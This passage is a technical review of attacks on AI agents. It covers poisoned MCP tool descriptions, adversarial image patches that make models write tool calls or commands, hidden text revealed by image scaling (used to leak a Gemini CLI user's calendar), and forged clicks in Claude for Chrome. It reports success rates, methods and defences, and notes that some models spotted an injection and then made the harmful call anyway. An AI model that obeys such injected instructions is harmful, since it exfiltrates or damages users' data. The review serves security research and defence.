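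For one task on GPT-4o, they tried the two pieces of the first version separately.

| Description contains | Retrieved | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both pieces | 100% | 99% |
| Retrieval piece only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection piece only | 65% | 63% |

The selection piece won almost every time the model saw it, and nearly all its failures came from the retriever.

The full experiment tested eight models, all now old, with two tool libraries. The first version of the attack succeeded against GPT-4o for 96% of requests with a library of 199 tools and for 85% with a library of 9,650. Across all eight models and both versions, success rates ranged from 70% to 100%. Even with the larger library, the retriever included the one malicious tool among its five candidates at least 95% of the time. This casts doubt on cosine similarity as a defence, because an attacker can write the tool's description to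 suit the embedding model.

The defences that Shi and colleagues tried mostly failed. Two models trained to ignore instructions in outside data, StruQ and SecAlign, still chose the malicious tool for 87% to almost 100% of requests. A detector that checks whether a text distracts a model from a known task missed every malicious description. Detectors that look for unnatural wording missed most of them, but each library had only seven malicious descriptions, so a miss rate of 86% means six out of seven.

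These defences look for instructions that don't belong, but the malicious descriptions contained little that was out of place. The model can't ignore the descriptions, since it needs them to choose a tool. Honest developers also have an incentive to write persuasive descriptions, so it is hard to tell advertising from an attack until the tool does harm.

### Attacks at every stage of a tool call

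*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares poisoned tool descriptions with attacks at later stages. It gives 10 models real tools and 2,000 test cases, then checks whether the harm happened, for instance whether a file changed. Its 12 attack types are five single attacks and seven combinations.

| Attack | Stage | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a description | Planning | 20.2% |
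| Unneeded argument | Invocation | 76.5% |
| Result that imitates the user | Response | 45.7% |
| False error message with instructions | Response | 39.2% |
| Instructions in retrieved data | Response | 20.0% |
| Description + imitated user | Several | 56.1% |
| Description + false error | Several | 52.9% |
| Lookalike tool name + false error | Several | 14.6% |
| Promotional description + false error | Several | 30.4% |
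| Promotional description + imitated user | Several | 32.4% |
| Promotional description + unneeded argument | Several | 42.5% |
| Redirection to another tool + unneeded argument | Several | 53.8% |

The average over all types was 40.4%. Requests for unneeded arguments worked best by far, but the published example asks only for the name of the underlying model, which is much less sensitive than a private key.

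GPT-5 followed instructions in tool descriptions 49% of the time, but it almost never obeyed a tool result that imitated the user (0.3%) or a false error (1.3%). This may be because its training covered hostile results better than hostile descriptions, or because descriptions reach it in the system message, among legitimate instructions.

### Whether more capable models are easier to attack

Zhang and colleagues report that more capable models were more vulnerable. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks under attack (86%) and also had the highest attack success rate (61%). Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate (20%), but it completed only 34% of user tasks. The harmful tasks also require working tool calls, so a model that is bad at using tools will look safe.

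To account for this, they multiply the share of user tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. GPT-5 scored highest, at 53%. It completed 84.3% of tasks, and 37.2% of attacks on it succeeded. It completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 and resisted far more attacks, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more vulnerable.

Newer results support this. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in July 2026 through 11 agent frameworks (software that connects models to tools) and one plain API connection. Attacks across its 45 scenarios, most of which used poisoned descriptions, succeeded 22.9% of the time. The rate was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%), but Mistral Large 3 (43.7%) did worse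 than Mistral Large 2 (21.6%). How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

Some of these low rates may not mean that the model resisted the attacks, though. DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of only 3.6% here but more than 60% in *MCPTox*. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how well the models did without an attack, so R1 may just have used the tools badly. There is better evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 resisted, because it explicitly refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in only 10 cases, but in four of them it identified the prompt injection in its text output and then made the harmful call anyway.

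### Checks on descriptions, servers and arguments

Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the frameworks they examined deliberately checked tool descriptions. They sent five reports of problems to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library was the wrong place for validation, and Microsoft replied that its AutoGen framework treats MCP servers as trusted. The maintainers of MCP's own software kit expect the application to review tool calls.

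The easiest check is to scan each tool description when the agent connects. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner with fixed rules that looked for commands, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they mentioned a related tool for a good reason. It missed instructions in other languages, instructions phrased as company policy, and instructions that arrived in tool results. The guardian model in the study by Dolcetti and colleagues caught every poisoned description but raised false alarms three times as often, though the two were tested on different data. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions an attack called ShareLock that spreads its instructions over several descriptions, which a scanner that checks them one at a time could miss.

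Scanning also does little good if the description changes afterwards, an attack Invariant calls a rug pull. In an example from Microsoft (2026), a finance team approves an outside tool for checking invoices. A later update keeps the tool's name and summary but changes its description to make the agent attach the last 30 unpaid invoices to its next call.

Pinning protects against tool descriptions that change after approval. The client stores a hash, a short fingerprint, of each approved description and blocks the tool if the hash changes. Someone then has to review the new text, which takes time even when an honest developer made the edit. Pinning a description can't help if it was hostile from the start, and the client should pin the server's software as well. The Hacker News (2026) recounts the case of postmark-mcp, an email tool that had fifteen clean releases before one added a line that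 secretly copied every email to an attacker, a change that might well have left the description's hash the same.

Separating servers limits what a poisoned description can affect. If a number-adding tool and an email tool never share a prompt, the first tool's description can't change how the model uses the second. Users lose some convenience, because much of an agent's usefulness comes from combining tools. A milder measure is to refuse a new tool whose name is already in use. The framework Pydantic AI does this, and attacks on it succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 23% to 26% for most of the other frameworks. The rule probably exists for other reasons, and it blocks only attacks that reuse a name.

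Developers can also limit a tool's arguments to what the task needs. The adding tool needed only two numbers, so a reviewer could have removed its free-text field before approving it. For necessary arguments, Microsoft recommends inspecting the contents for sensitive data before sending the call. Shadowing is harder to catch this way because the attacker's email address is a valid recipient. The check would have to compare the address with the user's request or trace where it came from.

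Blocking suspicious arguments can also disrupt legitimate tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a classifier that looks for risky tool use, on all 10 models. It cut the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks completed fell from 56.5% to 48.9%. With MCIP, GPT-5's combined score fell from 53.0% to 46.7%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a call may fail when a required argument is missing, and suggest cleaning the value before sending it on instead of blocking the call.

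## Images optimised to produce tool calls and commands

Small changes to the pixels of an ordinary picture, called adversarial perturbations, can make a model write a correctly formatted function call or command, which the software around the model may then run. These changes need no words, so a person or a scanner may have no text to read, as they would with a poisoned tool description.

Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probability of any chosen text. After many small adjustments, text that the model would not normally write can become almost certain, while the picture looks much the same to a person. Security researchers call this a white-box attack because it requires the weights. The weights of closed models such as GPT and Claude are not published, so an attacker who targets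 one usually has to make the image on an open model and hope that it also works on the target.

### A tool call appended to an ordinary answer

In *Misusing Tools in Large Language Models With Visual Adversarial Examples*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered images so that a model answered the user's question normally and then added a tool call. The chat products they had in mind remove the call from the reply before displaying it, so the user sees only the answer. A victim might find such an image on social media and ask a model to describe it.

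The attacker wants the model to write the call, the answer to sound natural and the picture to look unchanged. Fu and colleagues combined these aims in one formula. Let c be the user's message, x the original image, δ the pixel changes, y the ordinary answer and t the tool call. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

−log P(t | y, c, x + δ) − a × log P(y | c, x + δ) + b × ‖δ‖.

The expression −log P is zero when the text is certain and grows as the text becomes less likely. The first term is therefore small when the model is likely to write the call after its answer, and the second is small when the model is likely to give the same answer as for the unaltered image. The third term measures the size of the pixel changes. The attacker chooses a and b to set how much weight to give to a natural answer and an unchanged picture.

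Larger pixel changes make the tool call more reliable but the picture more suspicious. Holding the model to one exact answer is also wasteful, because a user will accept many different answers, but the call must be correct to the last character. If the model gets the tool's name slightly wrong, the software doesn't recognise the call and shows it to the user in the reply.

The attacker can't know what the user will ask, so Fu and colleagues averaged the formula over many questions, some about the picture and some not. They then tested the altered images on new questions. They tried five tool calls, with three pictures for each. For each call, the table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three pictures, where a success means the call matched the attacker's text exactly.

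| Call | Questions about the picture | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all emails | 90–98% | 55–78% |
| Send a short email | 92–100% | 58–69% |
| Send a longer email with a link | 0–100% | 0–56% |
| Book a ticket | 0–44% | 0–9% |
| Leak the conversation through a web address | 0–10% | 0–8% |

The paper's headline success rate of about 98% applies only to the three email calls, and only when the user asks about the picture. It includes any call in the correct format, whatever its contents. Averaged over those three calls and the three pictures, the model wrote a correctly formatted call 95% of the time and exactly the right one 82% of the time. With one picture, it wrote a valid call for the longer email 86% of the time but never with exactly the intended contents, so the software would have sent a slightly wrong email.

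The other two calls were much harder to produce. To book a ticket, the model had to write a long block of structured text full of special characters. To leak the conversation, it had to copy the user's own messages into a web address, so no single fixed output would work.

All these rates come from the best of three runs. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ranged from an almost perfect attack to a complete failure. The rates fairly measure what an attacker with the model's weights can achieve, because that attacker can also test several images and release the best, but they overstate the success of a single attempt.

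The altered pictures scored 0.87 to 0.94 for similarity to the originals, where 1 means identical. According to Fu and colleagues, people typically can't tell pictures scoring 0.9 or more from the originals. They also asked human judges whether the model's answers seemed natural. The share judged natural fell from 86% to 77% for questions unrelated to the picture, and from 48% to 37% for questions about it. They describe this as a drop of only about 10 points, but the second drop is nearly a quarter of the natural answers. The model was evidently already poor at describing pictures, which may have made the attack harder to notice.

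That model was LLaMA-Adapter, an open model that is now very old. It was the only one tested, so the results don't show how the images would have worked on any other model. But one observation from the study is still relevant: a user might well ask a model to delete emails, so safety training gives it no general reason to refuse the call.

A year later, Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to text in *Imprompter*. They computed prompts that look like gibberish but make a model extract personal details from the conversation and put them in a web address, which the chat software then visits. Someone might copy such a prompt from a website that promises help with cover letters. Text is harder to optimise than an image because a token can only be swapped for another one, not adjusted slightly like a pixel.

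Text prompts computed on open models from Mistral and the makers of ChatGLM also worked on both companies' commercial chatbots, which probably ran similar models. On Mistral's LeChat, the attack always triggered the tool call, and about 80% of the details it sent out were genuine personal information. The image version was tested only locally, on PaliGemma-3B, a small open model from Google.

### A patch of the screen that produces a program

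A chatbot user gives the attacker's picture directly to the model, but a computer-use agent works from screenshots, and the attacker controls only part of what they show. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) identified four constraints that the attacker has to deal with in that case. They placed the altered area, which they call a malicious image patch, in a desktop background or in an image on the social network Bluesky.

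- The patch can cover only the area that the attacker controls, which was about a seventh of the screenshot in these tests.
- A program called a screen parser processes the screenshot first. It draws numbered boxes around buttons, icons and text, and lists them for the model. The patch must sit where there are no boxes and must not cause new ones. The attacker also can't calculate the effect of each pixel on the parser's output, as they can for the model's.
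- The agent usually resizes the screenshot before passing it to the model, so the pattern has to survive resizing.
- The model's output must follow the exact syntax that the agent's software can run.

Earlier attacks steered an agent towards a harmful goal and left it to work out the steps. Aichberger and colleagues found that this often failed because the agent couldn't write a working program. Their image patch instead makes the model write out the attacker's whole program, so the attack doesn't depend on the agent's skill. They used two short programs, one that fills up the computer's memory and one that opens a pornographic website. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 vision models in Windows Agent Arena, a Microsoft test environment.

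The table shows how often the patches worked as conditions became less like those they were made for. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely next token, while at temperature 1 it samples tokens according to their probabilities. Ranges cover the two programs, and also the two patch positions where both were tested.

| Patch made for | Tested on | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
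| One request, one screen | The same request and screen | 100% | 100% |
| One request, one screen | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One request, one screen | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests and screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New requests, screens and parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |
| 12 requests, 12 screens | New screens, partway through a new task | 42–67% | 38–45% |
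| Three models at once | New requests and screens, same models | 100% | 93–96% |
| Three models at once | A fourth model | 0% | 0% |

A patch made for a dozen screens worked on new ones almost every time, while one made for a single screen failed on any other. But the new screens were similar to the originals, and the patch stayed in the same place. On the desktop, the icons moved but never covered the patch. On Bluesky, the other posts changed, but the one with the patch always came first.

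Aichberger and colleagues also tested the patch partway through a task, in which the agent had to open a browser, find Bluesky and summarise the latest posts. They inserted the patch into the screenshots once the agent had reached Bluesky. By then, the agent's prompt contained a record of its earlier actions, which the patch had not been made for. The patch worked less often than at the start of a task, but still in a large share of cases.

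In all these tests, an attack counted as successful if the model's output exactly matched the attacker's program. The researchers reason that the agent's software would then run the program, which is plausible because the software passes the model's output straight on. However, the success rates measure how often the model wrote the program, not how often a computer was harmed.

They also suggest that a patch could make an agent share the post that contains it, so that other agents would encounter the patch and share it in turn. They call this the first demonstration of a computer worm for such agents. That is premature, because neither of their two test programs made an agent share the post, and no patch spread from one agent to another.

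### From the written command to a changed machine

In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether such patches cause actual changes on a computer. A user gives an agent a harmless task, and while doing it the agent visits a technical web page with a patch in one of its images. The patch is meant to make the agent open a terminal, the window for typed commands, and enter the attacker's command. The researchers ran the tests on virtual machines, using web pages they controlled.

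The attacker had 15 goals, five each for stealing data, tampering with it and disrupting the machine. They included copying the user's private SSH key to another folder, adding a line to a settings file, deleting a folder of course notes and stopping a network service. One of the two pages imitated a project page on GitHub, and the other imitated an article on CSDN, a Chinese site for developers. Combining the 15 goals and two pages with four harmless tasks and five agents gave 600 cases, each run once.

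Liu and colleagues measured the attack at three stages. They recorded whether the model wrote the target text, whether the agent's software recognised the output as the intended action, and whether the machine had changed in the intended way by the end. The table gives the number of cases out of 120 for each agent.

| Agent's model | Wrote the target text | Action recognised | Machine changed |
|---|---|---|---|
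| Qwen3.5-4B | 107 | 80 | 67 |
| Aguvis-7B | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85 | 52 | 17 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 95 | 60 | 8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 120 | 30 | 0 |
| All 600 cases | 507 (84.5%) | 282 (47.0%) | 122 (20.3%) |

The first rate, 84.5%, comes from offline tests on stored screenshots and the second, 47.0%, from agents working on a live page, so their ratio of 56% does not show what share of the written commands got past the software. A browser may crop, compress or shift the patch, and the model may then never write the command. Some of the loss between the two rates therefore probably occurred before the output reached the software. The second and third rates both come from the live runs, so comparing them is more reasonable. The machine changed in 122 of the 282 cases with a recognised action, or 43%.

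The first measure can be misleading, as the results for UI-TARS show. The model wrote the target text every time in the offline tests, which would make it the most vulnerable of the five, yet the attack never changed its machine. In live runs, it failed at the attacker's task because it clicked in the wrong places and repeated actions, not because it recognised the attack. It might also fail at a user's task in this way. As with models that seem to resist tool poisoning because they are bad at using tools, a more capable version might well be less safe.

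The other agents failed in different ways. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting, and the two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes. The success rate for the other four agents combined is 55 out of 480, or 11.5%.

In one successful run, the user asked for help installing tmux, a program for managing terminals. The agent opened a terminal, copied a file into the attacker's folder, then continued the installation. A user who checked only whether the task was done would not have noticed the attack.

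### How far the tests resemble a real attack

The 20.3% comes from conditions that favoured the attacker in several ways. Most importantly, Liu and colleagues made each agent's patches using that agent's own model. A real attacker would have to know which model a visitor's agent runs on and have its weights, or else make a patch that works on several models. All five models are open and small, with at most 9 billion parameters.

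The patches also had to be in exactly the right place. In a separate test, a patch in its original position produced the target text in 11 of 12 tries. At eight nearby positions, with 12 tries at each, it failed every time. An attacker who controls a whole page may be able to fix an image's position, though the size of the visitor's window can still move it. A seller who uploads a product photo to a shop has no such control, because the shop decides where the photo goes and what appears next to it.

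Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, tested earlier image attacks in such environments and found success rates close to zero. They then made images using many simulated pages, varying the image's position and surrounding content, and these images succeeded substantially more often.

A newer method has largely overcome the problem, at least for simpler goals. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, made images that get an agent to choose the attacker's item from a list. When the item moved or its neighbours changed, the success rate fell by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of website. But choosing an item takes little text. The relevant part of the model's output averaged fewer than 10 tokens,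 compared with 33 and 52 for the programs used by Aichberger and colleagues. None of these studies shows that a patch can produce a long command from an arbitrary place on a page.

All four harmless tasks in *AgentHijack* required a terminal, for example to write a short note to a file or record which version of Python was installed. The agent was going to open a terminal anyway, so the patch mainly had to change what it typed. Liu and colleagues didn't test the patch on tasks that don't need a terminal, such as finding the cheapest glasses in a shop. There, the patch would also have to make the agent open a terminal, which a browser-use agent doesn't have.

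Finally, the data theft was incomplete. Copying a private key counted as a success once the copy was in the attacker's folder on the same machine, but a real attacker would still have to transfer it off the machine. Deleting files and stopping services, however, cause damage immediately, so for those goals the measured result is the actual harm.

### Whether an image made for one model works on another

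Many people use agents built on closed models, so much of the practical danger depends on transfer, where an image made for one model also works on another. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested this early on in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), using more than 40 open models and images designed to make a model answer harmful requests. The images always worked on the models they were made for but almost never on others. Making an image for eight models at once didn't help, and neither did choosing models that shared an image encoder (the part that turns a picture into numbers) or a language model.

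Schaeffer and colleagues found that images transferred only between nearly identical models, such as two versions from the same training run. Even then, transfer weakened as training continued. An image optimised for an early version scored about 88% for harmful answers on that version, but only about 40% on a version trained three times as long. An ordinary image scored about 30% on the longer-trained version. Images optimised against eight very similar models transferred strongly to a ninth in most cases.

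The malicious image patches fit this pattern. The patch made for three Llama 3.2 models failed completely on the fourth, even though that model was the base version of one of the three. It made the fourth model slightly more likely to output the target program, but not nearly likely enough.

Han and colleagues report much better transfer within model families. Their images succeeded 81.2% to 93.5% of the time on newer versions or close relatives of the model they were made for, such as when images made for Phi-3 Vision were tested on Phi-3.5 Vision, but only 4.5% to 23.8% of the time on unrelated models. The images made the attacker's choice more probable on every unrelated model, so luck can't explain all of the successes there. It may explain some, since an image that merely confuses a model will sometimes make it pick the attacker's item from a short list.

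The results within families probably differ because the image has to achieve more in some attacks than in others. An agent choosing from a list needs only a small push towards one item, but when the model has to write a 33-token program, a single wrong token can ruin it. The list results are more worrying for a company that builds an agent on an open model, because they suggest that an image that worked on one version may still work after an upgrade to the next.

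Altered images transfer to closed models when the attacker only wants to change what the picture seems to show. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, altered pictures using three open image encoders and showed them to ten leading commercial models. On average, 77.1% of the attacks made the model respond as if it were looking at a different scene chosen by the attacker. The rate was 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. An earlier method averaged 36.2% with the same three encoders. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made the effect stronger.

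Nie and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They compared the open encoders with those inside two other open models and found that the encoders represent pictures in similar ways, particularly in later layers. A change that makes one encoder represent a cat like a dog may therefore do the same in another. The exact wording of a tool call also depends on how the language model turns that representation into text, which seems to vary much more between models.

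An attacker who makes an agent misidentify an image can cause harm without controlling the syntax of its tool calls. *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) used small pixel changes to alter what closed models such as GPT-4.1 recognised in a picture, aiming to influence web agents' choices. A seller could use the same approach to make a shopping agent mistake a photo of ordinary glasses for the designer pair the user asked for. The agent would then order them through a normal tool call.

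Attackers may also be able to influence a closed model through an open model that processes its inputs. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) describes attacks on web agents built on GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. In some of these agents, a small open model wrote captions for the images on a page. An altered image made it write a false caption, which the closed model read as text. The attacker could optimise the image directly against the captioning model, so the attack did not need to transfer from one model to another. Another version of the attack used CLIP, a widely used open image encoder.

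*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) reports that images made on an open model got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and led it to answer harmful requests. The method looks for images that lead several models to comply instead of refusing. This weakens the negative result from 2024, but it concerns refusals rather than tool calls, which must follow one exact format while a harmful answer can take many forms.

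None of these studies shows an altered image making a closed model write an exact tool call or command. They demonstrate a risk to agents built on open models, which still matters because anyone can download the weights and test a patch in private. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if hundreds of millions of people used such agents, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of them. The arithmetic is correct, but the count should include only agents that run on a model the patch was made for or a closely related one.

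### What a check could catch

A scanner that looks for suspicious words will find nothing in these images, but software can try to destroy the pattern before the model receives it. Han and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on their own attack, which succeeded 91.9% of the time without any defence. They measured accuracy only on tasks the agent had previously completed correctly, so baseline accuracy was 100%.

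| Treatment of the images | Attack success | Accuracy on normal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Weak random noise | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| Strong random noise | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Only strong noise stopped even half of the attacks, and it also made the agent fail at about two-fifths of its normal tasks. Patches that must produce a whole command may be more fragile, since many failed on live pages in *AgentHijack*, but nobody has run the same comparison on them. An attacker who expected a particular treatment could also account for it when making the image, as Aichberger and colleagues did with resizing.

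Checking the model's output looks more promising. An attacker can disguise the image, but the command in the output has to be in plain, exact syntax or the software won't run it. Aichberger and colleagues suggest, but didn't build or test, a separate component that reads only the user's request and the agent's next actions. It never receives the screenshot, so a patch can't affect it directly.

Such a component would need to examine the command itself. In *AgentHijack*, a rule that stopped the agent from opening a terminal would have blocked every attack, but also every harmless task. Liu and colleagues propose specific checks on actions such as copying files, changing settings and stopping services. A monitor that compared the command with the user's request could have caught the copying of a private key, which has nothing to do with installing tmux. The attack using the altered photo of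 the glasses would be much harder to catch, because the agent places exactly the kind of order the user asked for.

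## Products that ran tool calls without an effective check

The attacks with optimised images required access to a model's weights and were mostly run in test environments. Since August 2025, researchers have used simpler methods to make widely used products carry out an attacker's instructions. Some of these products took the action without showing the user an approval prompt. Others showed one, but it gave the user too little information, or the attacker could answer it.

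### Text that appears when an image shrinks

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes an attack on AI products that shrink large images before sending them to a model, as many do. An attacker can prepare a picture that looks harmless to the user at full size but shows readable instructions in the smaller version the model receives.

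If the software keeps one pixel from every 4 × 4 block, a picture of 2,000 × 2,000 pixels shrinks to 500 × 500, and the model receives only 250,000 of the original 4 million pixels. The attacker can write a message in those pixels and leave the rest as an ordinary photograph. At full size, the message appears as scattered dots that a person may not notice.

The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel per block. Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic interpolation, blend several pixels into one. Bicubic interpolation calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones but gives some much more weight than others, so the attacker mainly alters those. If all 16 counted equally, changing a few would barely affect the result, and changing most would be visible. In Trail of Bits' example, the altered pixels are in a dark part of the picture. When the software shrinks the picture, the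 background there turns red and the black letters of the message stand out.

The attacker has to know how a product shrinks its images, because software libraries implement even the same method differently. Trail of Bits worked this out from the distortions that each product introduced into test pictures, such as checkerboards and concentric circles. TechRadar's *AI chatbot users beware* traces the general idea behind the attack to a 2020 paper from TU Braunschweig. Earlier attacks mainly targeted older computer vision systems that accepted only one image size.

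The shrunken picture contains ordinary words, which any model that can read them might follow, so the attacker doesn't need the model's weights. Closed models are therefore much easier to attack this way than with optimised pixel patterns. Trail of Bits got the attack to work through Gemini's web interface and API, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI product. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, which displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user wouldn't have seen the version the model read. Trail of Bits doesn't report how often the attacks succeeded.

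### How Gemini CLI leaked a calendar

The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Trail of Bits connected it through MCP to Zapier, a service that lets an agent act in thousands of other apps. The attack then took four steps.

1. The user gave Gemini CLI an innocent-looking picture. The program showed no preview of what the model would receive.
2. The software shrank the picture, and the hidden message appeared.
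3. The model treated the message as an instruction and called Zapier's tools.
4. Gemini CLI ran the calls without asking, and data from the user's Google Calendar went to the attacker's email address.

This was possible because the user couldn't see the model's input and the program sent the data without requesting approval.

A preview of the shrunken picture would show users what the model receives, but it doesn't help if nobody looks at it, for example when the agent fetches the picture by itself. Trail of Bits prefers limiting the size of uploads and never shrinking them, so that the model receives the same picture the user sees. It advises against simply looking for a safer scaling method. None of these measures would add the missing approval step. An attacker could put the same instructions in an email or on a web page, and the product would still send out the calendar data without asking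 the user.

Trail of Bits recommends requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call. A user who had asked about a picture would then have seen a request to email calendar entries to a stranger, and could have refused it without knowing anything about image scaling. Confirmation is more valuable than the preview because it also works against other kinds of injection.

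It is less clear who should have provided that confirmation. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's server, which set Gemini CLI to trust the server and approve all its calls. The Gemini CLI documentation says this trust setting is off by default and warns people to use it only for servers they completely control. Zapier's customers don't control Zapier's server. Both accounts can be correct, because the default that Trail of Bits used came with Zapier's setup, not with Google's program. A user who followed the setup would have switched off every confirmation, perhaps without realising it.

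Zapier's current setup command doesn't include the trust option, so a new installation should require the user's approval before running a tool call. People who connected Zapier earlier may still have the old setting.

In June 2025, the security company Tracebit separately told Google about a way to make Gemini CLI run hidden commands that sent data out. Google fixed that flaw on July 25. According to SC Media, Google responded that its security model for the program centred on sandboxing, which limits what commands can do on the user's machine, although Tracebit pointed out that the sandbox was off by default. A sandbox would probably not have protected the calendar, because the data was stored online and the agent reached it through a service that the user had connected on purpose.

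A configuration file in a project folder can also contain the trust setting, so a stranger who supplies the project might supply the setting too. In April 2026, Google fixed a flaw in automated workflows that let a planted configuration file run code on the machine hosting the agent. The Hacker News reports that someone must now explicitly trust a folder before Gemini CLI uses its configuration files.

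### InkJect and images in code repositories

In July 2026, the security vendor DeepKeep announced an attack on coding agents that it calls InkJect. The attacker hides instructions in an image in a public code repository. When a developer asks a model to build something based on that repository, the model reads the image as part of the job. This account, carried by IT-Online, comes from DeepKeep, which has a commercial interest in solving the problem.

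DeepKeep hid the words in the image with methods such as white text on a white background. Unlike the Trail of Bits attack, this one doesn't depend on shrinking the image. Skewing the text alone defeated scanners that extract words from images, but the model could still read it. In one test, a developer asked for a basic information page, and the model also added a member login system with an administrator account for the attacker.

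DeepKeep names GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and says it notified OpenAI and Anthropic. It gives no success rates, so the login system might have appeared in most runs or in very few.

DeepKeep also reports that models which flagged and refused an attack in text followed the same kind of instruction in an image. This is plausible, since whether Granite 3.3 resisted a fake order also depended on where the order appeared. But DeepKeep goes too far when it concludes more broadly that the guardrails of major AI companies don't extend to images, because Anthropic's classifiers already cover screenshots, though perhaps not every image that a coding agent opens.

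Asking the developer for permission to edit files would not have stopped this attack, because the developer wanted the agent to edit files. Someone would have had to read the resulting code to catch it. A reviewer would probably notice an entire login system on a simple information page, but could easily miss a smaller change, such as one weakened password check.

### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

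Claude for Chrome, also called Claude in Chrome, is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude read pages and act on them. It works in the user's browser, where their accounts are already signed in. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* argues that every action the extension takes is therefore sensitive.

On April 27, 2026, the security company LayerX reported a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension to Anthropic and named it ClaudeBleed. The extension accepted commands from any script running on the claude.ai website, and other browser extensions can add scripts to that site. Another extension with no special permissions could therefore send Claude any prompt. Shrivastava, in *Claude's Chrome extension vulnerable to exploitation despite a fix*, lists demonstrations that included sharing files from Google Drive, sending emails and copying code from private GitHub repositories.

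The researchers also reported that they could weaken some of Claude's confirmation steps with repeated approval prompts, a technique they called approval looping. They could also make a risky action look safe to the model by changing buttons or hiding warnings on a page.

Anthropic replied that it already knew about the problem. According to LatestLY, it released version 1.0.70 on May 6 with more security checks and approval steps. Anthropic also stopped outside scripts from writing their own prompts and limited them to nine fixed tasks. This was an improvement, but Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that Anthropic had restricted what a caller could ask for without restricting who could call.

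Another company, Manifold Security, reported on May 21 that a rogue extension could still start those nine tasks. One reads the user's Gmail, another the latest Google Doc and its comments, and a third the calendar. A click on a certain button on claude.ai started a task, but Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person or a script had made the click. Browsers record that difference, so Manifold's proposed fix was a single line of code.

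In the default mode, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. The default is safer, but the user may see an ordinary request to read email, with no sign that another extension started it.

Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day and then closed it, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem as part of ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, dated July 7, and found that it still accepted forged clicks. As of July 14, there was no patch. Manifold had also found that a setting in the extension's own web address could switch off all permission checks. Only the extension could create that address, so nobody could exploit this remotely without another flaw, and Anthropic closed that report as informative.

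Manifold classed the forged click as indirect prompt injection, but it fits that term only loosely. Anthropic wrote the text of all nine tasks, so the model received a legitimate prompt and didn't mistake data for an instruction. The attack worked the same way whichever Claude model the user had selected. When Anthropic took the extension out of beta in August, its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* credited better defences against instructions hidden in web pages, emails and form fields, but a forged click contains no hostile text for such defences to detect.

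Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, separates bugs like these, which a vendor can fix, from the permissions an agent has while it works. After any patch, the extension can still read the user's email, and an attacker who finds another way to control it gets the same access.

Researchers also attacked agents other than Claude for Chrome that summer. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents within about ten days of July. They used different methods, including an attack on an agent's memory.

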